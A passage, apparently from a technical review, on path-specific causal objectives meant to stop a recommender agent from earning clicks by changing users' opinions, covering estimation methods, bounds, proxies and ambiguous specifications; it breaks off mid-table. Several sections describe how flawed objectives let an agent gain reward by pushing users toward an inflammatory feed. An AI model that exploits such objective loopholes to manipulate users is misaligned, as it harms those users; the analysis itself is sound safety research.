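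Counterfactual randomisation can measure some path-specific objectives that ordinary experiments cannot, where the routes separate at the action but a hidden common cause is present. In the one-step recommender with an unmeasured trait, an experimenter who could apply the tailored feed to engagement and the plain feed to opinion would see an average of 25 clicks in one model and 10 in the other. Raghavan and Bareinboim found the same advantage in a simulated speed-camera audit. Ordinary experiments left a range of possible values for the nested probability in the natural direct effect, while randomising the colour that the software received narrowed the range to the true value, 0.686.

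This may not be possible with a recommender. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* stresses that a counterfactual can be mathematically well defined even if an experimenter can't produce it, so the experimenter's capabilities have to be stated as separate assumptions. A ticketing program and the traffic around a car are separate systems, and an auditor can give them different information. But a user's engagement and opinions both come from one person reading one page. Unless different parts of the feed affect each of them, as in the example with articles and comments, the experimenter can't switch the two routes separately.

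The multi-step objective for preferences is still not achievable, because it has a recanting witness and nobody can run the same mechanism twice on one person. But a mechanism can be run twice if the shared intermediate variable is the output of a program, such as a module that ranks articles. The designer can save the program's state and random seed, run it once with each action, and pass one output along the permitted route and the other along the forbidden one.

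## Estimable substitutes: random draws, bounds and proxies

If a permitted and a forbidden route both pass through a user's engagement or reading time, the designer may have to give up on estimating the path-specific effect exactly. The designer could instead estimate a similar quantity that ordinary data do determine, or keep the original quantity and calculate how large or small it could be.

### Giving each user a random opinion

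In 2014 VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins proposed a substitute for natural effects that is easier to estimate. As *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, each person gets a mediator value drawn at random from the distribution among untreated people, independently of that person's potential outcomes. Statisticians call the results randomised interventional effects.

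Write G(0) for an opinion drawn at random from those that users hold with the plain feed, and G(1) for one drawn from those they hold with the tailored feed. The direct and indirect effects are then

E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))] and E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]

In the feed example, the random-draw direct effect and the natural direct effect are both 8 clicks. In the variant where the users who are always hard-line click most, the random-draw direct effect is still 8, but the natural direct effect is 12.

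This substitute doesn't need cross-world independence, because the lottery breaks any link between a user's opinion and that user's clicking. The analyst still has to assume that opinion and clicks have no unmeasured common cause under either feed. The substitute can be estimated even with a recanting witness, as long as that variable is measured. However, it is a different quantity from the original effect. The result of 8 is the number of extra clicks the tailored feed would get if a lottery assigned opinions in the proportions that the plain feed produces.

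Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, objects that this may have little to do with mediation. He proposes a "sharp null criterion": a measure of an indirect effect should be zero whenever no individual is affected through the mediator. Random-draw effects can fail it. Take 100 users who all click 10 times with the plain feed, whatever their opinion, and who respond to the tailored feed like this:

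| Users | Opinion with plain feed | Opinion with tailored feed | Clicks with tailored feed if moderate | Clicks with tailored feed if hard-line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Moderate | Moderate | 10 | 50 |
| 25 | Hard-line | Hard-line | 10 | 50 |
| 25 | Moderate | Moderate | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | Moderate | Hard-line | 10 | 10 |

Only the users in the bottom row change their opinion, and their clicks do not depend on it, so the tailored feed gains no clicks by changing opinions. But it raises the share of hard-liners from 25 to 50 per cent, and being hard-line adds 20 clicks on average across all users. The random-draw indirect effect is therefore 0.25 × 20 = 5 clicks. It is not zero because the random draw assigns some of the new hard-line opinions to users whose clicks do depend on their opinion.

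The designer could answer Miles's objection by recording more about the users. If the designer knows in advance whose clicks depend on opinion, and draws opinions separately within that group and within the rest, the indirect effect is zero, as it should be. More generally, Miles's objection applies "without stronger assumptions". Random draws within groups of users who share the same recorded features give the natural effects if there is no recanting witness and cross-world independence holds within each group, but analysts turned to random draws to avoid assuming cross-world independence.

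Another reply is to interpret the quantity literally. Miles discusses other causal interpretations, and a health agency that can change how common a condition is, without choosing who gets it, may want this kind of forecast. The quantity is less useful to the designer of a recommender. In the example, the true direct effect is 10 clicks, but the random-draw version is only 5, with the rest attributed to changed opinions.

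### Recanting twins

Iván Díaz proposed a more selective substitute in 2023, which replaces only the variable that causes the conflict. In the earlier example with two indistinguishable models, that variable is engagement, S: scoring feed 1 requires S(1) on the direct route to clicks and S(0) on the route through the opinion change V. Díaz's method puts a "recanting twin" in place of S(0): a value T(0), drawn at random from the engagement that users show with feed 0. The effect along the permitted route becomes

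E[Y(S(1), V(T(0)))] − E[Y(S(0), V(T(0)))]

The twin's engagement is the same in both terms, so only the user's own engagement changes. The result is zero if the feed never changes anyone's engagement or if engagement has no direct effect on anyone's clicks. This is a route-by-route version of Miles's criterion. Experiments can estimate the result because they no longer have to show which values of S(0) and S(1) belong to the same person.

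The method assumes the independent-errors model, so it handles recanting witnesses but not hidden links between worlds. The table of 100 users has no recanting witness, so the twin effect through opinion equals the natural effect, which is zero. The usual formula would still return 5.

The two-model example shows how far a twin can be from the original. Because the draw T(0) is independent of S(1), feed 1 scores 8/9, just as it would if S(0) and S(1) were independent. The default is also scored with a twin, which raises its score from its actual click rate of 5/6 to 17/18.

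| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Path-specific effect of switching to feed 1 | +1/6 | 0 |
| Recanting-twin effect | −1/18 | −1/18 |

The twin effect is negative, although the effect it stands in for cannot be negative in either model. In model 2 that effect is zero, because no user's clicks change along the permitted route. Some users in that model are engaged by feed 0 but not by feed 1. They click anyway, because feed 0 would have changed their opinions, but some of their twins' opinions stay the same. Díaz's guarantee still holds, since it covers only routes that would have no effect whatever values the other variables took.

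*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* examines how often such disagreements occur. Suppose expected clicks are linear in engagement and opinion, apart from a term γ × engagement × opinion. The formulas in the paper then imply that the twin effect along the direct route differs from the original by

γ × Cov(change in engagement, opinion)

where the covariance is taken across users. With no interaction, γ is zero and the two effects agree exactly. They also agree if the feed changes everyone's engagement by the same amount. Otherwise the gap depends on the unknown pairing of S(0) with S(1).

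Data can partly check the twin effects, because they determine both the sum of the two original effects through engagement and the sum of the two twin effects. If the sums differ, at least one twin effect must be off by at least half the difference. But equal sums don't rule out a large error. In the two-model example, both sums are −1/6, yet each twin effect is off by 2/9 in model 1. For outcomes with two values, the paper also gives upper limits on the gap between each twin effect and the original effect.

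The paper's simulations varied four parameters over 320 combinations in each scenario and computed true effects from ten million simulated people. With a continuous mediator, the two kinds of effect disagreed in these shares of the settings:

| Shared variable | Outcome | Ranking of routes differs | Sign differs, direct from shared variable | Sign differs, through mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
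| Continuous | Continuous | 37.5% | 8.1% | 18.8% |
| Binary | Continuous | 59.7% | 13.1% | 23.3% |
| Continuous | Binary | 47.8% | 27.5% | 18.4% |
| Binary | Binary | 56.2% | 24.1% | 36.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 56 per cent as the highest rate for rankings, but the second row exceeds this. Rankings disagreed more often as the correlation between the shared variable's two potential values became more negative. The twin decomposition includes a leftover term meant to signal a recanting witness, but the term's size did not predict the disagreements, and it is exactly zero in the two-model example.

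These percentages describe a grid of invented parameters, so they shouldn't be read as error rates for real studies. Where all the variables but the mediator were binary, many of the sign errors were also small, typically below 0.05. And if a route pushes every individual's outcome in the same direction, the twin effect has the right sign. But an agent that compares a new action with the default acts on the sign of the difference. A designer who can't rule out that a feed engages some users and bores others has no guarantee that this sign is right.

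### Reporting a range

Bounds give an interval for the answer to the original question. Robins and Richardson derive bounds on the natural direct effect for binary variables in the single-world model, where cross-world independence may fail. Let qₘ be the share of users with the plain feed who hold opinion m, and let pₘ be the share of users with the tailored feed and opinion m who click.

1. The natural direct effect depends on the share of users who would hold opinion m with the plain feed and would also click with the tailored feed and opinion m.
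2. The share with the first property is qₘ. The share with the second is pₘ, by independence within one world.
3. The overlap of two groups can't be larger than the smaller group, so it is at most min(qₘ, pₘ). If the groups together exceed the whole population they must overlap, so it is at least max(0, qₘ + pₘ − 1).
4. Adding up over the two opinions and subtracting the click rate with the plain feed gives

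Σₘ max(0, qₘ + pₘ − 1) − P(Y=1 | A=0) ≤ NDE ≤ Σₘ min(qₘ, pₘ) − P(Y=1 | A=0)

These bounds are sharp, meaning that the same data and assumptions don't allow a narrower interval. Suppose that with the plain feed, 80 per cent of users are moderate and 20 per cent of all users click. With the tailored feed, 30 per cent of moderates and 80 per cent of hard-liners click. The natural direct effect then lies between −0.1 and 0.3. The mediation formula gives 0.2, but the data alone don't show whether the effect is positive.

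The interval narrows if nearly everybody holds the same opinion with the plain feed. With 95 per cent moderates it runs from 0.05 to 0.15, and with 100 per cent it narrows to a single value, because we then know what everyone's opinion would have been. Robins and Richardson note that their bounds are tighter than those of Kaufman and colleagues, who allow an unmeasured common cause of mediator and outcome.

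A similar argument gives the range for feed 1 in the two-model example, if the noise in the other mechanisms is independent. Let p be the share of users whom neither feed engages. Feed 0 fails to engage 1/3 of users and feed 1 fails to engage 2/3, so

max(0, 1/3 + 2/3 − 1) ≤ p ≤ min(1/3, 2/3)

and p lies between 0 and 1/3. Under the objective, half of these users don't click and everybody else does, so the score is 1 − p/2. It therefore lies in [5/6, 1]. Model 1 has p = 0 and sits at the top of the interval, while model 2 has p = 1/3 and sits at the bottom.

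A cautious agent could, for example, score each action by the lower end of such an interval. Feed 0 scores exactly 5/6 because the default involves no second world, so any penalty on feed 1, however small, makes the agent keep feed 0. The rule favours the default by construction, so a designer who adopts it should be confident that the default is acceptable.

A less conservative rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the score lost by picking the wrong feed. If feed 1 carries a penalty of 0.05, choosing it loses at most 0.05, while staying with feed 0 could lose 0.117, so the agent switches. With the earlier penalty of 0.1, switching could lose 0.1 and staying could lose 0.067, so it stays. An agent could also refer the decision to a person whenever the intervals overlap. It would not need to do so with no penalty, or with one above 1/6, because the same feed is at least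 as good throughout the interval.

### Varying the correlation that nobody can observe

The ends of an interval may correspond to models that nobody believes. Sensitivity analysis shows how the answer moves between them. In the two-model example, let ρ be the correlation between S(0) and S(1). The share of users whom neither feed engages is then 2/9 × (1 + ρ), and feed 1 scores

1 − (1 + ρ)/9

The data allow any ρ from −1 (model 1) to 1/2 (model 2). With the penalty of 0.1, feed 1 is better only if ρ is below −0.4, which would mean that users who are engaged by one feed strongly tend not to be engaged by the other. People who know the users may have a view on whether this is true, and the designer can ask them. If some people simply like reading more than others, ρ is probably positive and feed 0 is the better choice.

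In *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015) developed this approach for a treatment with two mediators, where the first, M₁, affects the second. Four routes lead from the treatment to the outcome, and each has eight possible effects, depending on whether the treatment is on or off along the other three. There are 24 combinations of these effects that add up to the total effect. Some of the effects require both M₁(0) and M₁(1) for the same person. If M₁ is normally distributed, only the correlation between the two is missing. Daniel and colleagues represent it by κ², the share of the unexplained variation in M₁ that carries over between the treated and untreated worlds.

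1. Fit ordinary regressions for both mediators and the outcome.
2. Choose κ between 0 and 1. For each person, draw one piece of noise that is common to both worlds, with a share κ² of the variance, and a separate piece for each world.
3. Use these to simulate M₁(0) and M₁(1), then the second mediator and the outcome for every combination of treatment settings.
4. Average the differences to get each effect, and repeat with other values of κ.

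They applied it to 1,275 men from Izhevsk, Russia, to see how heavy drinking raises blood pressure. The mediators were body mass index and GGT, an enzyme measured in the blood. Heavy drinkers' systolic pressure was 7.6 mmHg higher (95 per cent confidence interval 3.9 to 11.4). About 3 mmHg of this went through GGT alone and about 5 through neither mediator, with little evidence of an effect through body mass index.

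Changing κ from 1 to 0 barely changed the results. The direct effect that moved most went from 5.11 to 4.91. This fits the pattern seen with the twins, because the missing correlation has no influence without interactions, and the evidence for interactions in these data was weak. The result is reassuring for this dataset, but it is little evidence about a recommender whose hard-line users respond much more strongly to a tailored feed.

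Varying κ also covers only correlations between 0 and 1, because noise that the two worlds share cannot produce negative ones. In the two-model example, such an analysis would give scores from 5/6 to 8/9 and miss those above 8/9, up to 1, including the cases where feed 1 is better. It also would not test the other assumptions, such as the absence of unmeasured common causes.

### Proxies for a hidden variable

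When the obstacle is an unmeasured variable, proxy methods use two measured variables that carry information about it. In an invented example, users with a hidden trait click 40 times a month and others click 10 times. In a survey, 80 per cent of users with the trait and 20 per cent of the rest answer yes to a question. If each yes counts as 50 clicks and each no as 0, users with the trait average 0.8 × 50 = 40 and the others 0.2 × 50 = 10. The survey answers therefore reproduce the average clicks of any group of users, whatever share of them has the trait.

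A function that does this is called a bridge function. Because the trait is hidden, the trainer needs the other proxy to find the values 50 and 0. Suppose users' past comments sort them into two groups, and the trait is present in 20 per cent of the first and 60 per cent of the second. The first group will average 16 clicks, and 32 per cent of its members will say yes. The second will average 28 clicks, and 56 per cent will say yes. Only values of 50 for yes and 0 for no fit both groups. The calculation works if the comments are related to clicks and survey answers only through the trait, and if the proxies vary enough with the trait. If the trait has several categories, each proxy needs at least as many.

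Two papers from 2026 apply this to path-specific effects. Both use "recanting witness" for any variable that the treatment affects and that affects both the mediator and the outcome. The effect they estimate runs from the treatment directly to the mediator and then to the outcome. It branches off at the treatment and depends on only one value of the witness per person, so it would be identifiable if everything were measured. Neither method recovers the missing pairing of S(0) with S(1).

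Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, use two proxies to handle an unobserved witness. One proxy must be unrelated to the mediator and outcome, given the witness, the treatment and the recorded background features. The other must be unrelated to the treatment, the mediator and the first proxy, given the witness and those features. The treatment and the mediator must have no other unmeasured common causes with what they affect, although the witness and the outcome may share one. The method also needs a cross-world assumption that the proxies do not help test: given the recorded features, the mediator a person would have under one treatment must be independent of the witness and outcome the same person would have under the other.

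In simulations with 1,000 people and linear equations, their 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value in 93.0 and 91.7 per cent of runs. The intervals from analyses that treated the proxies as the witness contained the true value in 21 to 34 per cent of runs.

Wu and colleagues then used a long-running American survey to estimate how a college-preparatory track at high school affects adult wages through test scores. The hidden witness was a set of traits such as self-discipline, for which they used two proxies. One combined lateness, absence and homework time, and the other combined suspensions, fights and arrests. The gain in test scores raised wages by $3.18 an hour with everything else as it would be on the college track, but lowered them by $3.47 with everything else as it would be on the general track. The researchers suggest that high scores without matching non-cognitive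 skills may lead to friction at work. That is possible, but the estimate also requires that the track has no direct effect on suspensions, and schools may well discipline students on the two tracks differently.

Bai and colleagues treat the opposite case, in which the witness is measured but a hidden cause affects the treatment, the witness, the mediator and the outcome. Here the proxies stand in for the hidden cause. One proxy can be related to the treatment and the other to the outcome, but neither can be linked to the witness or the mediator except through the hidden cause and the recorded features. Cross-world independence must also hold among people with the same value of the hidden cause, although nobody has observed that value.

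Their estimator combines four sets of bridge functions and needs only one set to be right. In simulations, its 95 per cent intervals contained the truth in 95.2 to 96.6 per cent of runs, whichever set was right. Intervals from methods that relied on a single wrong set contained it in as few as 5.8 per cent. The simulated data satisfied the assumptions about proxies and worlds, so these results show that the estimator works when those assumptions hold.

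Bai and colleagues use data on 174,042 births in the United States to study whether good prenatal care prevents premature birth by reducing pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Smoking is the witness. Earlier analyses had found that care increased the risk of premature birth through pre-eclampsia, perhaps because care leads women to stop smoking and withdrawal makes pre-eclampsia worse. With the smoking route excluded, Bai and colleagues estimate that care lowers the risk by 0.06 percentage points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.07.

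They consider this more plausible than the earlier results. But their proxies are marital status and high blood pressure before pregnancy, and they must assume that high blood pressure has no effect of its own on pre-eclampsia. This is hard to accept, because doctors regard it as one of the main risk factors for the condition.

A recommender's designer may be able to choose better proxies. In the earlier example with an unmeasured trait, the tailored feed engaged combative users in one model and the others in the second, and no experiment could distinguish the two models. A survey about temperament, taken before anyone saw a feed, would distinguish them even if its answers were unreliable. Users who seemed combative in the survey would be more likely than others to become engaged by the tailored feed in the first model, and less likely in the second.

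## Where the specification has no single meaning

In the two-model example, experiments cannot show whether feed 1 scores 1 or 5/6. A designer who could observe how every user would respond to each feed could tell which score is correct, but would still have to decide which opinions to fill in, which variables belong in the graph and what the agent will do later. These decisions can change which action scores best, and the designer could not make them by collecting more data.

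### One instruction, several scores

In the two-model example, feed 0 engages two thirds of users and feed 1 engages one third. A user's opinion changes (V = 1) exactly when the feed engages them, and a user clicks unless engagement, opinion change and a coin toss are all 0. The instruction "reward clicks, but not clicks gained by changing opinions" has several readings, which differ in the value of V that the click equation receives:

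| Value of V in the click equation | Feed 1 | Feed 0 | Better feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's actual V (ordinary objective) | 2/3 | 5/6 | Feed 0 |
| The same user's V under feed 0, model 1 | 1 | 5/6 | Feed 1 |
| The same user's V under feed 0, model 2 | 5/6 | 5/6 | Tie |
| A random draw from users' V under feed 0 | 8/9 | 17/18 | Feed 0 |
| Frozen at 0 | 2/3 | 5/6 | Feed 0 |
| Frozen at 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
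| The same user's V under feed 1, model 1 | 2/3 | 1 | Feed 0 |
| The same user's V under feed 1, model 2 | 2/3 | 5/6 | Feed 0 |

Freezing V at 0 gives the same scores as the ordinary objective, because opinion changes never produce an extra click in reality. In this example, only engaged users change their opinions, and they click whether or not their opinions change.

But the matched counterfactual, which gives each user the V they would have had under feed 0, raises feed 1's score in model 1 from 2/3 to a perfect score. The extra third comes from users whom feed 1 bores but feed 0 would have engaged, changing their opinions. The objective therefore credits feed 1 with clicks that depend on opinion changes feed 0 would have caused. Pearl's definition requires this, but a designer who wanted to reward good service might not want it.

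If feed 1 is the default instead, feed 0 gets this credit and scores 1, while feed 1 scores 2/3. In model 1, the objective therefore gives the higher score to whichever feed is not the default.

If a trainer fills in V for both feeds without regard to the individual user, the result never favors feed 1. Feed 0 leads by P(V=0)/6, which is 1/6 when V is frozen at 0, 1/18 with the random draw, and 0 when V is frozen at 1.

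Farquhar and colleagues' definition keeps each user's noise fixed, so it requires the matched counterfactual. But their policy baseline and state baseline both draw the delicate state from a probability distribution, given the state in which the agent acts, so the result may differ from what the same user would have experienced. This doesn't change the average score in one-step problems with independent noise, but it can when there is a recanting witness. Here the draw gives feed 1 a score of 8/9, which is wrong in both models.

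The ranking even depends on how the trainer scores the default, feed 0. If the trainer uses random draws for feed 1 but actual clicks for feed 0, feed 1 scores higher, 8/9 to 5/6. With random draws for both, feed 0 scores higher.

A draw can still remove the incentive to control V, since the agent's action doesn't affect the draw. Farquhar and colleagues put decoupled approval, an earlier proposal, in this category. It rewards the agent for an action sampled separately from the same policy instead of the action it took. The separate sample protects the reward from tampering, but it isn't an estimate of what would have happened to a particular user.

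### A default that moves

Weinberger distinguishes a "sufficient" direct effect, which starts from the default state and adds the treatment, from a "necessary" one, which starts from the treated state and removes the treatment. A woman who does not take the birth-control pill and wonders what it would have done to her is asking about the first, while a woman who takes it and wonders what would have happened without it is asking about the second. Both questions make sense, and Weinberger leaves open whether calling one state the default is just a practical choice.

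The choice of default can change which action is best for an agent that optimises the effect. In the earlier example with plain, tailored and inflammatory feeds, the plain feed is the default and leaves 20 per cent of users hard-line. The tailored feed then scores 20 and the inflammatory feed 17. But a company that already runs the tailored feed might naturally treat that as the default. The tailored feed leaves 60 per cent of users hard-line, and with this default its score rises to 30 and the inflammatory feed's to 31.

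The agent now chooses the inflammatory feed. Earlier, it made the same choice because a trainer wrongly estimated that 60 per cent of users would be hard-line under the plain feed. Here 60 per cent is correct for the chosen default, so a better estimate would not help.

A company that keeps updating its default to the feed it currently runs would go from the plain feed to the tailored one, and then to the inflammatory one, which turns everybody hard-line. The agent would gain nothing from changing opinions at any step. The fixed-state baseline can produce the same sequence without anyone deciding to update it, because it uses the opinions users hold when the agent acts, and after a month of the tailored feed, 60 per cent of users are hard-line. A designer can prevent this by recording users' original opinions, but then has to decide how long those opinions should count, since people also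 change their minds for good reasons.

### Redrawing the graph

Whether a route is direct depends on how much detail the graph contains. An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) observes that almost any direct effect becomes indirect when we look more closely at the mechanism. Its example is the effect of race on wages through racially segmented labour markets. An analyst can draw this as a single arrow or add a variable for a worker's position in those markets. Likewise, the arrow from feed to clicks could stand for better headlines or for longer or more frequent visits.

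Splitting an arrow in this way is harmless if the new variables don't affect anything on the other route. Weinberger says in a footnote that an investigator need not know what lies along the direct route, but must assume that nothing there causes the mediator on the indirect route.

The two-model example violates this condition. Suppose a designer leaves out engagement and draws only the feed, the opinion change and the click. The graph then appears to contain no recanting witness, and the mediation formula gives feed 1 a score of

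1 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/6

This is correct in model 2 and wrong in model 1. Adding engagement to the graph reveals the recanting witness and shows that the formula was unjustified.

When engagement is missing from the graph, whatever makes some users more easily engaged becomes a hidden common cause of opinion change and clicking. With that cause drawn in, the smaller graph has a recanting district, so the effect is not identifiable whether or not engagement is recorded. Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, find it paradoxical that recording an extra variable can make an effect impossible to identify, but the extra variable does not destroy any information.

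An experiment that set users' opinions could expose the missing variable. Among users of feed 1 whose opinions do not change, half click. If the experimenter kept every feed 1 user's opinion from changing, two thirds would click, because the group with unchanged opinions would then include the engaged users. Without such an experiment, the designer could easily trust the smaller graph.

A graph can also be too coarse for the instruction. If the designer merges engagement and opinion change into one variable called "response to the feed", the only path runs from feed to response to clicks. Cutting either arrow removes all of the feed's influence on clicks, so the designer cannot permit engagement while forbidding opinion change. Stating the objective requires a more detailed graph, which may show that experiments cannot determine the objective. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is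 unclear how to "carve up reality" into variables in real settings.

### An alternative that stays identifiable

Gong and Zhu propose a different definition of a path-specific effect that remains identifiable when there is a recanting witness. They treat causation as a transfer of information, and separate what an arrow carries from what the receiving mechanism does with it. Their path intervention works like this:

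1. Let the system run as usual under the actual action.
2. Make a copy of each variable along the chosen path. The first arrow carries the new action, and later arrows on the path carry the values of the copies.
3. Let all arrows from outside the path carry the original values.
4. Give each copy fresh random noise, independent of the noise in the original system.

Suppose feed 0 is running and the designer sends feed 1 along the path from feed to engagement to clicks. Write s for the original engagement and s′ for its copy. The probability of a click is then

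Σ P(Y=1 | s′, v) · P(s′ | feed 1) · P(v | s) · P(s | feed 0) = 8/9

where the sum runs over s, s′ and v. The data supply every factor. The formula does not need the pairing of S(0) with S(1), because the fresh noise makes the copy of engagement independent of the original.

The result is therefore the score from the random draw, not the matched counterfactual of 1 or 5/6. If the designer sends feed 0 along the path while feed 0 is already running, the action hasn't changed, but the formula gives a click rate of 17/18 instead of the actual 5/6. Resampling a user's engagement while keeping the opinion change from the original draw creates combinations that never occur in the real system.

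Gong and Zhu say their quantity has a different interpretation from a nested counterfactual. In the simplest mediation graph, with independent noise, the two agree on average. When there is a recanting witness, their method measures something different, so its identifiability does not solve the original problem. A designer can still adopt it as an objective, but doing so means choosing one row of the table over another.

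### When two mediators are not separate things

All these definitions assume that one mediator can change while another stays the same, which may not be possible for some mediators. Suppose an article reports that the city council lied about its budget. A designer might want to count clicks that come from informing the user, but not those that come from lowering the user's trust in the council.

If the user first learns about the lie and then gradually loses trust, knowledge causes distrust. Knowledge is then a recanting witness, and the objective has a definite value that experiments can't determine. But believing that the council lied may be part of distrusting it. In that case, the objective depends on how often someone would click if they believed the report but trusted the council's honesty as much as before. It is doubtful that such a person could exist.

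The feed example shows how much can depend on such people. The natural direct effect of 8 clicks is an average over three groups:

0.2 × (40 − 20) + 0.4 × (15 − 10) + 0.4 × (x − 10)

The first two terms cover users whose opinion is the same with either feed, and they contribute 6 clicks. The last term covers the forty converts, and x is the number of clicks they would make if they read the tailored feed but stayed moderate. The example sets x to 15, the figure for users who did read it and stayed moderate, so this term adds the other 2 clicks. If, for the converts, being hard-line is the same thing as understanding the articles, then neither x nor the total has a correct value.

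Users who read the same articles but keep their old opinions are evidence that reading the articles doesn't always change opinions. If no such users exist, the designer has little reason to think the equation for clicks is meaningful for that combination of articles and opinions.

### The dispute over social categories

Philosophers and legal scholars have discussed this problem mainly in connection with race and sex. The central assumption is modularity, the idea that each mechanism in a causal graph can change without altering the others. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues that modularity fails for such categories.

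Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female ones, but the gap disappeared within departments. It arose because women applied more often to competitive departments. The usual causal graph has one path directly from sex to admission and another through choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that this treats sex as a trait a person has independently of its social consequences. They argue that many of its supposed effects are part of what makes sex a social status, so changing those effects while holding sex fixed would change what the variable means.

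They mistakenly describe the natural direct effect as what happens when sex changes and applicants choose departments freely, which is the total effect. This mistake does not weaken their objection, because the natural direct effect requires modularity just as much.

Kohler-Hausmann's *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) rejects the idea of detecting discrimination by imagining a change of race in otherwise identical people. A 2019 essay in Phenomenal World extends the criticism to path-specific methods, which still switch race at the top of a diagram and then keep only the effects along approved paths. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) explains why the relation between a category and its defining features does not fit into a causal graph. Each determines the other at the same moment, so drawing them as separate variables creates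 a cycle.

Defenders of causal methods have offered several replies:

- **Several smaller interventions.** *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) treats an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together.
- **Changing a signal.** Weinberger, in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, notes that many experiments change a signal of race, not race itself. An experimenter who changes the name on a job application does this.
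- **Leaving the equations intact.** *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses backtracking counterfactuals. Instead of overriding a variable's equation, these ask what earlier circumstances would have had to be different, and so avoid assuming modularity.

The reply about signals leaves some difficulties unresolved. Weinberger accepts that whether something counts as a signal of race depends partly on sociological and normative questions. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) makes a similar objection to studies that define the effect of race through its perception.

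These arguments apply only partly to the recommender. In the debate about race, the disputed variable is the cause. The recommender's cause is the feed, which a designer can change at will, so the dispute is instead about the mediators in the user's mind. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann remark in a footnote that their criticism also applies to inherent psychological traits, but their main argument concerns social categories. Whether it covers a particular opinion has to be argued case by case.

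Manipulating signals therefore helps only if different parts of the feed affect different mediators, as the articles and the persuasive comments do. A single sentence that both informs and persuades cannot be divided this way. Backtracking does not help much either. A path-specific objective evaluates the click equation with the new feed and an opinion formed under the default feed, and that combination does not arise if every equation stays intact and the user has only one feed.

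Splitting the mediator into specific components seems more useful. The designer could replace "opinion" with separate measures, such as beliefs about the budget, trust in officials and willingness to hear the other side. Some of these may vary independently even if others do not. The designer could then permit changes in factual beliefs and forbid changes in willingness to listen. The new instruction is clearer, but it differs from the original, and someone has to decide which components to protect.

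### Many ways to divide the same total

Even with well-defined mediators, the specification is also ambiguous if the designer wants to give routes different amounts of credit, because the total effect can be divided among them in more than one way. In the feed example, we can divide the total effect of 18 clicks in two ways. If we switch the direct route first, it contributes 8 clicks and the opinion route contributes 10. If we switch the opinion route first, it contributes 4 and the direct route contributes 14. The 6 clicks from the interaction between the routes count toward whichever route we switch second. A designer who gave opinion changes half credit would therefore score the tailored feed at 8 + 5 = 13 with the first order and 14 + 2 = 16 with the second.

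The number of possible decompositions grows quickly with the number of mediators. With two mediators, where the first affects the second, there are four routes and eight possible effects for each, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations. Daniel and colleagues found that 24 of these are decompositions, one for each order in which we could switch the routes. If neither mediator affects the other, only three routes remain and there are six decompositions. For n mediators in causal order, there are (2ⁿ)! decompositions, or 40,320 for three mediators.

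More data would not show which decomposition is right, because all of them describe the same system. Also, when the first mediator affects the second, only 8 of the 32 effects are identifiable without knowing the joint distribution of the first mediator's values under the two treatments. All 8 are effects along the direct route or the route through the second mediator alone, so each of the 24 decompositions contains effects that are not identifiable.

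Daniel and colleagues suggest averaging over the decompositions. In the feed example this gives the direct route (8 + 14)/2 = 11 clicks and the opinion route 7. They note that they know of no intuitive interpretation of this average for two or more mediators. For training an agent it has a more serious defect, which appears when we add the inflammatory feed:

| Version of the direct effect | Tailored feed | Inflammatory feed |
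|---|---|---|
| Opinions as under the plain feed | 20 − 12 = 8 | 17 − 12 = 5 |
| Opinions as under the new feed | 30 − 16 = 14 | 45 − 20 = 25 |
| Average | 11 | 15 |

The inflammatory feed scores better under the average. Half of the average uses the opinions that the new feed produces, so the agent can raise its score by changing those opinions. Averaging the decompositions therefore restores the incentive that the designer wanted to remove.

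An objective that simply permits some routes and forbids others avoids this, because every forbidden route carries the default. The designer should then score the permitted routes together, since their separate effects may not sum to their combined effect.

### What the agent will do next month

If actions have lasting consequences, an action's score also depends on what the agent does afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues calculate the score by assuming that the agent will later follow the policy it currently expects its future self to follow. A different assumption about that policy can give the same action a different score.

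Suppose a promotion this month would make each of next month's clicks count twice. All users will return whether or not it runs, and it has no effect on their opinions. Its value is then the number of clicks per user next month, with opinions filled in. Three specifications give three answers:

| Feed assumed for next month | Feeds behind the filled-in opinions | Value of the promotion |
|---|---|---|
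| Plain | Plain in both months | 12 |
| Tailored | Plain in both months | 20 |
| Tailored | Plain this month, tailored next month | 30 |

If the promotion costs 15 clicks per user, it is worth running in the second and third cases but not the first. At 25 clicks, it is worth running only in the third.

The third row follows from the formal definition, in which the default replaces only the present action and the agent's expected policy chooses every later one. The filled-in opinions therefore include changes the agent will cause next month. The second row follows from a policy baseline, in which a trusted policy chooses every action. Farquhar and colleagues present this baseline as a way to estimate the quantity in the definition, but the two can differ even with a perfect simulator.

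Under the definition, the filled-in opinions change whenever training changes the agent's policy, so the usual proofs of convergence do not apply. The policy baseline avoids this problem, but it needs a trusted policy for the whole period, and the designer must choose that policy as deliberately as the default action.

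## Experiments with simulated agents

In a simulation, researchers specify the default action, the variables and the agent's later policy. A path-specific objective then has a definite value, and researchers can observe how an agent trained on it behaves. The experiments in this section date from 2019 to 2024 and use agents that are tiny by 2026 standards, so the results are better evidence about how the method works than about how well it would work in a product.

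### A person in the way

The first test by Farquhar and colleagues has an agent trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way round is slow. The short way runs beside a river, and a person is standing on it. The agent has three actions:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
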